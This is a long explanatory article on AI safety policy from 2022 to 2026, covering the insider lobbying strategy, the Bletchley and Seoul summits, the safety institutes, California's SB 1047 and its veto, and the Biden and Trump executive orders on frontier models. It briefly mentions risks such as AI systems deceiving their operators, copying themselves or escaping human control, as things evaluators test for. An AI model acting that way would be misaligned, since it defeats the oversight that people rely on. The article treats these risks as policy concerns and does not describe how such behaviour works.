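# The 2024–2025 political reversal on AI safety and what it did to a field that had turned to policy

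## How AI safety came to depend on governments, 2022 to 2024

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harms, which range from people using AI to make biological weapons to AI systems escaping human control. The field consists of the organisations, researchers and funders whose main aim is to prevent such harms. It is small, and much of its money has come from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good.

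AI safety work divides roughly into technical work and governance work. Technical researchers study the AI systems themselves. They try to make a model do what its developers intend (alignment), explain what happens inside it (interpretability) and measure what it can do (evaluations). Governance work, which includes advocacy, deals with the laws, institutions, standards and politics that constrain AI developers. The two overlap. For example, designing a test for dangerous biological knowledge is technical work, but the test may matter mainly because a minister will act on the result. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of people in governance work grew about fivefold, while the number in technical work roughly doubled.

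Much of the policy that the field asked for applies only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws usually identify these models with a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as 10^26. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to reach that number, and 25,000 such chips would need about 46 days, so only a handful of companies could cross the threshold when legislators first set it. The threshold is useful because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. But it is a crude proxy for capability, because better methods let later models do more with less computation.

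### The insider strategy

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months politicians needed a view on a technology most had never thought about. In the spring of 2023, hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By June, when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced plans for a global summit, policymakers were in a panic, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

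Safety advocates responded with an insider strategy, seeking policy change by briefing officials and placing experts in government, with little public campaigning. The policy writer Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, explains why it worked. Politicians in 2023 knew that they were ignorant of AI and said so. Few people could explain the subject well, so those who could were welcome in almost any office, and they gave their advice about risk along with the explanation. They could also talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big technology companies, because neither side had yet heard the other's version.

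In Britain the briefings reached the top of government. Henry de Zoete, who arrived in Downing Street in 2022, told the country's most senior civil servant about a briefing that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had given at the White House. The executives had admitted that they did not fully understand how their own models worked and could not be sure of the risks. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same thing. In early 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, played Prime Minister Rishi Sunak a convincing deepfake of Sunak's own voice. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, briefed the prime minister that year on whether AI posed an existential threat. These details come from *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), a New Statesman investigation based on dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous. Several of the people who delivered the warnings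 ran companies that any resulting rules would govern.

In Washington the strategy relied more on staff. Congress and the federal agencies had too few people who understood the technology, and the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (called Coefficient Giving since November 2025), helped supply them. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that started in 2022. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three chief lieutenants on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Horizon's director told Politico that the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did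 not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks.

In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, circulated a plan to require developers of advanced AI to get licences. Alstott claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet; RAND said this was because the draft was not final. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded AI policy think tanks also appeared in Washington that year, most of them linked to effective altruism. Critics objected at the time to the donors' influence, which Fortune (2023) described as covert.

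Safety advocates probably influenced the focus of the British summit more than the decision to hold it. Leicht credits Sunak's repeated meetings with them for both the summit and the safety institute that came with it, but Dunn gives reasons to share the credit. Sunak had spent time in Silicon Valley and already found the technology unsettling. Britain also had no leading models of its own, having let Google buy DeepMind in 2014, so convening other countries was about the only role open to it.

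### Bletchley, Seoul and the safety institutes

Delegates from 28 countries, including the United States and China, and from the European Union met at Bletchley Park in Britain on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The safety field, which had spent years trying to get a hearing, describes the problem in similar terms.

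The governments' commitments were much weaker than their diagnosis. They resolved to cooperate and to build "risk-based policies", though they recognised that their approaches might differ. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring dangerous capabilities, but imposed no duties on companies. They also backed a report on the state of the science, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, to chair the group writing it.

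The most lasting result of Bletchley was a new kind of public body. Britain turned a £100 million taskforce, set up earlier in 2023, into the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). The United States created its own institute the same month, inside the federal agency for technical standards, with a first budget of $10 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the reasons for having such a body. Only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, mostly the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. Some tests, such as tests of whether a system can help with weapons, also require secret knowledge that only a state holds.

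Ministers asked UK AISI to evaluate advanced models, carry out and support safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The evaluations would cover misuse, harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. Ministers wanted it to start by building the means to test powerful new models before launch.

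The UK government said its AI Safety Institute was "not a regulator". The institute would not certify any system as safe and would have no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies shared information with it voluntarily, and by April 2024 many had not given outside testers access to their newest models before release. A safety institute of this kind could discover that a model was dangerous and tell ministers, but stopping the model would require a law that Britain had not passed.

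The second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly filled that gap with promises. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Under the text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company assesses the severe risks of its models before release and, where appropriate, during training. It decides in advance at what point such a risk would become intolerable and explains how it will keep its models below that point. If it cannot do so, it undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each signatory was to publish a framework describing these steps before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

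The Seoul thresholds are levels of risk that each company defines for itself with outside advice, whereas a compute threshold is a number in a law, and a court can check whether a developer passed it. A company that broke its Seoul promise would face only embarrassment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found many of the commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that copied the best practice of all its peers would have scored 54 per cent.

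People who welcomed the commitments at the time mostly saw them as a first stage. In the official announcement, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Bengio said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, called them a foundation for domestic regulation. At Seoul, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government. The plan therefore depended on what governments did next. Only legislation could enforce the companies' pledges, and the new institutes could test models only as long as governments funded them and developers gave them access.

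### Three measures of the reversal

From late 2024, several governments changed direction on AI safety. This political reversal involved changes in obligations (what governments required of AI developers), institutions (which ones they maintained) and language (how they spoke about risk).

Obligations are duties with legal force, such as reporting a large training run or publishing a safety plan. In mid-2024 there were few to lose. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some reporting from the developers of the largest models, and the European Union had adopted an AI Act whose duties for general-purpose models would start only in August 2025. Judging institutions requires looking at their budgets, staff, remit and access to models. Language covers speeches, communiqués and names, and officials can change it very quickly. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means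 for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 the US government began writing "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

UK AISI is an example of an institute whose name and stated priorities changed while its testing of frontier models continued. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and stressed crime and national security. He said in the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". That was not quite true, since the announcement also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. By December the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models since its founding, its director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review*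 (Beaumont, 2025).

The main events from September 2024 to December 2025 do not all point the same way:

- 29 September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models.
- 5 November 2024: Donald Trump wins the US presidential election.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's executive order on the first day of the new term.
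- 10–11 February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris. The United States and Britain decline to sign the final declaration.
- 14 February 2025: Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- 3 June 2025: The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
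- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- 2 August 2025: The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
- August 2025: Technology investors and executives launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on US elections), to oppose strict AI regulation.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a law that makes frontier developers publish their safety frameworks.
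- 19 November 2025: The European Commission proposes to delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws.
- Later in December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models.

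## California's SB 1047 and the governor's veto

On 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, the California Senate voted 32 to 1 for SB 1047, a bill written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The bill would have made promises like the companies' Seoul commitments legally binding. After heavy amendment, it passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9 in August, according to Bustamante's summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September, a day before the deadline.

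### Whom the bill covered and what it required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A model was covered if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million, as reasonably estimated by the developer using average cloud prices when training began. The threshold was lower for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

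Suppose that a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and rents for $4 an hour (an invented price). Three training runs near the threshold would come out like this:

| Training run | Operations | Market cost | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 million chip-hours at $4 | 0.94 × 10^26 | $104 million | No, too little computation |
| 28 million chip-hours at $4 | 1.01 × 10^26 | $112 million | Yes |
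| 28 million chip-hours at $3 | 1.01 × 10^26 | $84 million | No, too cheap |

All of the bill's duties would apply to the developer that spent $112 million and none to the one that spent $104 million, although their models would probably be about equally capable. The $84 million run would also be exempt, although it is the same run as the $112 million one at a lower rental price. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold each year, but the bill fixed the dollar amounts, apart from inflation. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) says legislators added the cost test so that falling prices would not bring small companies under the law.

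The duties concerned "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if a model caused it with little human supervision, through conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

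SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check compliance, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before release, the bill required the developer to test the model, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and add safeguards. It barred the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required a yearly outside audit from 2026 and gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, to the state's attorney general.

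The attorney general could sue for damages or a court order, and could seek civil penalties if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the market cost of the training computation for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For the covered developer in the table, that is $11.2 million and $33.6 million. To decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol and how faithfully it had followed it. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that AI developers already owed reasonable care under the ordinary law of negligence. On their reading, the bill mostly clarified an existing duty, though it gave the state new powers to enforce it.

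Under the bill, developers of covered models could not have stopped employees from reporting dangers to the state or punished them for it. This protection would also have applied to warnings about a company's smaller models. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough capacity to train a covered model.

### What the August amendments removed

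Wiener amended the bill on 15 August 2024 after objections from companies, academics and open-source developers. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. By his account, Wiener dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state office to oversee developers, and moved its main tasks to an existing agency, under a nine-member board. Developers would no longer have to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury or specify their tests before training. They would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, instead of providing the "reasonable assurance" of safety that earlier drafts required.

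The most important change was that the state could no longer seek civil penalties for careless practices that had not yet caused harm or an imminent risk. Brookings judged that this change, which Anthropic had requested, significantly weakened the bill. The final text still let the attorney general ask a court for an order before any harm, and Anthropic listed that power among its remaining concerns. Brookings therefore slightly overstated the change when it said the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent.

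Some of the deleted provisions had drawn false criticism. Y Combinator, an investor in startups, had promoted the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, but perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement. The deletions did not satisfy opponents. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, complained that Wiener had eliminated the Frontier Model Division "in name only", since a Board of Frontier Models remained. The board did keep some power, because it had to approve the agency's regulations.

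### Supporters and opponents

The other two sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), which they published with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists a coalition much broader than the safety field: more than 70 academics, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several large unions and about 180 artists. Elon Musk also backed the bill. Supporters argued that it would make binding the promises big developers had already made to governments.

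Most Californians seem to have supported the bill, though the size of the majority depended on the question. A post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, reports that they favoured it by 62 to 25 per cent in a poll with wording that people on both sides had agreed on. The sponsors preferred to cite a figure of 77 per cent.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that weapons risks were a matter of national security, which federal agencies were better equipped to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported.

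Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, criticised provisions of the bill in a letter of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren argued that nobody yet had standard tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm, so a law could not sensibly depend on them. Lofgren also thought the bill neglected demonstrable problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. The letter's most practical objection was that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, if they had to answer for what strangers did with them, and that the small companies that build on those models would suffer.

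The August amendments addressed only part of this last objection. They clarified that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, which excluded copies of open models that other people had downloaded. But developers would still have had to take reasonable care before releasing an open model. That could have been a real constraint, because according to Brookings, people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

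The same day OpenAI declared its opposition, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It valued the requirement to have a safety protocol and be honest about it, because nothing then prevented companies from misleading the public about their safety tests. It also expected serious misuse of AI to become possible within perhaps one to three years. Its remaining worries were mostly about how state officials might use their powers.

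Three of the largest AI companies fought the bill, and its duties fell on developers spending more than $100 million on a single model. Both facts make it hard to believe that the bill was a plot by large companies to burden their smaller competitors, as many opponents claimed. Anthropic did shape the text, but it mostly asked for weaker enforcement, which would have helped any company under the law. A more defensible worry is that small firms would have lost access to open models from large ones, even without a plot.

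### Newsom's reasons, premise by premise

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, conceded a good deal to the bill's supporters. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the state might have to act without Congress. His case against the bill runs roughly as follows:

1. Cost and computation are poor guides to risk. Smaller, specialised models may prove as dangerous as the largest ones or more so, and a law that ignores them could give the public a false sense of security.
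2. Rules should follow use. The bill does not consider whether people use a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and it imposes strict standards on large systems even when they perform basic functions.
3. Rules for a young technology must adapt quickly and rest on evidence about how AI systems are developing, and the bill's rules do not.

Newsom's premise that small models can also be dangerous may well be true, although he gave no example. But it is a weak reason for a veto, because lawmakers could have extended a law that covered only some dangerous models, while the veto left all of them uncovered. Wiener said that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, doubted that a lower threshold would have made Newsom more likely to sign, since opponents had spent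 months demanding that the bill spare small developers.

Newsom could have made a stronger version of the argument. The state agency could lower the number of operations that triggered the law, but not the $100 million minimum. If better methods or cheaper chips had pushed the cost of dangerous models below that minimum, the agency could not have covered them without new legislation.

The objection with the most support among serious critics was that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called this the bill's "fundamental problem". Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, compared the liability rules to penalising carmakers for road accidents. The comparison is poor, since carmakers are liable for defective designs, and the bill would similarly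 have made developers liable for failing to take reasonable care.

Whether to regulate how AI models are used depends on the harm. If an employer screens job applicants with a biased model, the state can regulate the employer, and the model's size hardly matters. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen will not obey rules about use, so the last company the law can usefully reach is the one that made the model. Mowshowitz adds that a capable general model can serve almost any function, and that nobody can control how it is used once the developer has released it for download. SB 1047 dealt only with mass casualties and damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars, the cases in which regulating use works worst. Newsom's description was also misleading, because the bill set no standards for particular functions, and a business that used a covered model for customer service would have had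 no obligations under it.

On adaptability, the bill let each developer write its own protocol, required it to review the protocol every year, and required the state to update the computation threshold annually. Newsom praised the US AI Safety Institute as a model of evidence-based work, but the bill already required developers to consider that institute's guidance and required the state's own guidance to be consistent with it. The complaint about evidence is stronger. Wiener called it "patently absurd" because eminent researchers had helped with the bill, but their involvement does not show that the danger starts at 10^26 operations, and nobody had evidence of that in 2024. The threshold was a defensible guess about which future models would deserve a closer look.

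### Why he vetoed it

Newsom's earlier public remarks support only part of his veto message. On 17 September he told a technology conference that he feared a "chilling effect" on the industry, was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and found other AI bills on his desk "more surgical", according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He went on to sign 17 narrower AI bills that year, so his preference for regulating particular uses looks sincere. But there is no sign that he had complained earlier about the bill's neglect of small models. Wiener told KQED, for *California Blinks*, that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was before the legislature and could still be changed.

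There is plenty of evidence that industry and members of Congress pressured Newsom, but less that this pressure decided the outcome. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* reports that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor, as a lobbyist. Ron Conway, a Newsom donor with stakes in several AI companies, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. House Democrats from California publicly asked Newsom to veto it, a step Government Technology called "admittedly unusual" for a state bill, and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it. Google and Facebook spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, but the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) notes that this sum also covered dozens of other policies. Supporters lobbied too, and the bill's sponsors counted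 more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September. Days before the veto, Newsom said that a bill like this depended on "who the last person on the call was", which, if he meant it, would mean that access mattered a great deal.

Of the possible reasons for the veto, Newsom's own political interests are the hardest to separate from the others. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall vote in 2021. In Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (White and Korte, 2024), Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, said that angering technology donors was frightening for anyone considering a run for president. But the bill was popular with voters, and Newsom had defied the industry before, for instance by signing limits on addictive social media feeds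 for children. California's budget also rises and falls with the income taxes of wealthy technology workers, so a governor who believed that the bill endangered this revenue could have had a legitimate political reason to veto it, regardless of donors.

Most likely, Newsom was already inclined to protect the industry, heard from many people he trusted that the bill was dangerous, and saw little to gain by overruling them. The objection about small models probably did not influence him much.

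### What the veto ruled out

Newsom rejected SB 1047's design but left room for a different frontier AI law. On the day of the veto, he promised to work with the legislature on new rules and named a group of experts to advise on them. Supporters of the bill were suspicious, partly because the group's best-known member, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047 and ran an AI startup that had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. But the Office of the Governor of California (2025) released the group's report on frontier AI in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Because SB 53 also singles out developers of frontier models, he is unlikely to have objected in principle to treating the largest models differently.

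Some of the bill's supporters thought that its authors had made the veto easier. Anthropic had warned before the final vote that they took too long to see the importance of minimizing burdens, and Kohler and Klaus blame arguably unnecessary provisions such as the perjury penalties. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed the bill, suggested afterwards that the safety field pursue audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately. In the same post, which Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, he urged the field not to retaliate by forming a general alliance against AI with unions and campaigners against disinformation.

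The veto changed developers' obligations less than the reaction to it suggests, since no developer lost a duty it already had. But it showed that opposition to frontier regulation was strong among Democrats before Trump won the presidency. Lofgren welcomed the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024), saying that Congress and the Biden administration were both "moving on AI governance". OpenAI had likewise pointed to Biden's executive order as the kind of federal policy that should replace state law. Trump revoked the order less than four months after the veto.

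## US federal policy after the 2023 executive order was revoked

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the main federal measure that put legal duties on developers of frontier models. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can tell them to use powers Congress has already granted but cannot create new ones, and the next president can revoke it by signing another order.

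### What Order 14110 did

The order's duties for developers rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to demand reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

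Under the 2023 order, a developer had to tell the government its training plans, who held the finished model and how they protected it from theft, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. The order addressed models that could help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or escape human control through deception. These risks closely match the ones the safety field focuses on.

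Biden's order only required developers to disclose information. A developer whose tests showed that its model could help someone make a pathogen had to report the result, but the order did not stop it from releasing the model, as SB 1047 would have. OpenAI, which had preferred Biden's order to a state law, was therefore proposing a duty to report in place of a duty to make models safe.

The order also gave federal agencies well over a hundred tasks, most of which had nothing to do with frontier models. The outcomes of some of the main ones were quite different:

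| Part of the order | Position in January 2025 | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports on frontier training runs and large clusters | Commerce had begun collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September | Lapsed, with the rule unfinished |
| Guidance on the risks of generative AI | Complete since July 2024 | Survived as voluntary guidance |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Framework complete since April 2024 | Trump ordered a revision in May 2025 |
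| Chief AI officers, and rules for agencies' own use of AI | In force since March 2024 | Survived in revised rules of April 2025 |
| Shared computing for academic researchers | Pilot running since January 2024 | Survived, with the new administration's support |

Documents that agencies had finished and officials they had appointed could stay in place after the order was revoked without a new instruction, but the reporting duty needed one to continue. If the Commerce Department had completed its permanent rule, Trump's officials would normally have had to publish a proposal to repeal it and consider public comments, which takes months. Even then, Congress could have struck down the rule by simple majority while it was still recent.

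The reporting requirement ended before anyone could learn much from it. By outside estimates, the first publicly released models trained with more than 10^26 operations, such as xAI's Grok 3, appeared in February 2025, a few weeks after the order was revoked.

### Revocation and the AI Action Plan

Republicans promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal Order 14110, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. He did so through Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on many subjects.

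Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It declared a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI and placed no duties on developers. It directed White House officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan, and during that time the federal government had no replacement for Biden's policy on frontier models.

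The plan that came out on 23 July 2025 was more welcome to safety researchers than the January orders had suggested. The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025) is mostly about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American technology. But it also acknowledges that the most capable models may soon pose new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It made these recommendations on the subjects that matter most to the safety field:

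- On evaluation, CAISI, the renamed US safety institute, should test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. Agencies should also build up the science of measuring what models can do.
- On security, the government should help share information about AI-related threats to critical infrastructure, prepare to respond to AI incidents, and require institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.
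- On interpretability, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, should lead a programme on understanding, controlling and hardening AI systems. The plan justifies this by noting that even developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output.

Much of this would have fitted into Biden's order, but the plan left out the duty to report and told the federal standards agency, NIST, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk. The administration therefore kept the parts of the old agenda on weapons, national security and research into how models work, and dropped those on social harms.

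The plan was advisory, so it did not bind companies, and agencies could carry out its recommendations only as far as their budgets allowed. Congress had not written it into law by January 2026, when the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) announced a hearing to help members decide which parts to turn into legislation.

### Claude Mythos and the order Trump would not sign

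On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at attacking computer systems that the company withheld it from the public. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, a $100 million coalition to prepare companies' defences. Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, quotes the head of the security firm Palo Alto Networks as saying that the time between breaking into an organisation and stealing its most valuable data had shrunk from days to minutes. The firm sells protection against hackers and so has reason to stress the danger, but the administration evidently took the danger seriously. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of Glasswing, although it had no written policy on who could use a frontier model.

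White House officials then drafted an order on government review of new models. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release, and a clearing house would coordinate repairs to vulnerable software. The draft contained no penalties and expressly ruled out licensing. Some industry officials still wanted the 90 days cut to 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

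Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May, with technology executives attending, but called the event off hours beforehand. Lee attributes this to a phone call from David Sacks, an investor who had previously been Trump's "AI czar". Other technology leaders reportedly called as well, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order* reported that Trump said publicly that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". That is an odd objection to a voluntary scheme, unless Trump expected it to become compulsory, as Sacks's allies in the industry did.

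Lee concluded on 29 May that federal AI safety regulation was on "indefinite hold". On 2 June, Trump privately signed Order 14409. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) called it nearly identical to the abandoned draft. The main difference was that the period of government access fell from 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". That seems right about the text, but the episode also showed that a few phone calls could stop a federal policy on the day of its signing, which would be much harder with a bill that had passed Congress.

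### What the June order created

Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), defines a "covered frontier model" by its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Several agencies develop a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to be covered. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

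Under the text, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. Public release would normally come later still, so the government could know about a model well over a month before the public did, if the developer chose to take part. News reports often described the 30 days less precisely, as a review before public release.

The two presidents' orders approached the same problem in almost opposite ways:

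| | Biden's Order 14110 | Trump's Order 14409 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Computation used in training | Score on classified tests of cyber ability |
| Risks considered | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyberattacks |
| Developer's part | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access and consultation |
| Lead agencies | Commerce Department | NSA, Treasury, Homeland Security |

Trump's order is triggered by a direct measure of a model's hacking ability, which partly addresses Newsom's complaint that computation is a poor guide to risk. It would cover a small model that was unusually good at hacking. But developers cannot tell from a published number whether they are covered, and outsiders cannot check the NSA's decision. The trigger also leaves out most of what worried the safety field in 2023. The order would not cover a model that could help with a pathogen or deceive its operators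 but was mediocre at hacking.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. It was the first of the president's orders to address such testing, but CAISI had already been testing models under voluntary agreements. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasted the policy with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and repeated that nothing in the order authorised compulsory licensing.

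An executive order alone could not have authorised compulsory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that this would need a new law or an existing power that the order did not invoke, and predicted that courts would quickly block any attempt without either.

### Voluntary review in practice

Events in June made the legal argument seem rather irrelevant. The administration had Anthropic's new public model, Claude Fable 5, shut down over security fears. Then, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration. The company said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". Because it agreed to the request anyway, there was no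 licensing rule for a court to strike down.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had in effect made prior approval compulsory. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same view from the other side of American politics. The order allowed 60 days to design the voluntary framework, so it did not yet exist in June, when officials shaped the release of both models through pressure and whatever other powers they had. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* therefore gets the sequence slightly wrong when it says that the government used its "voluntary" system to do this.

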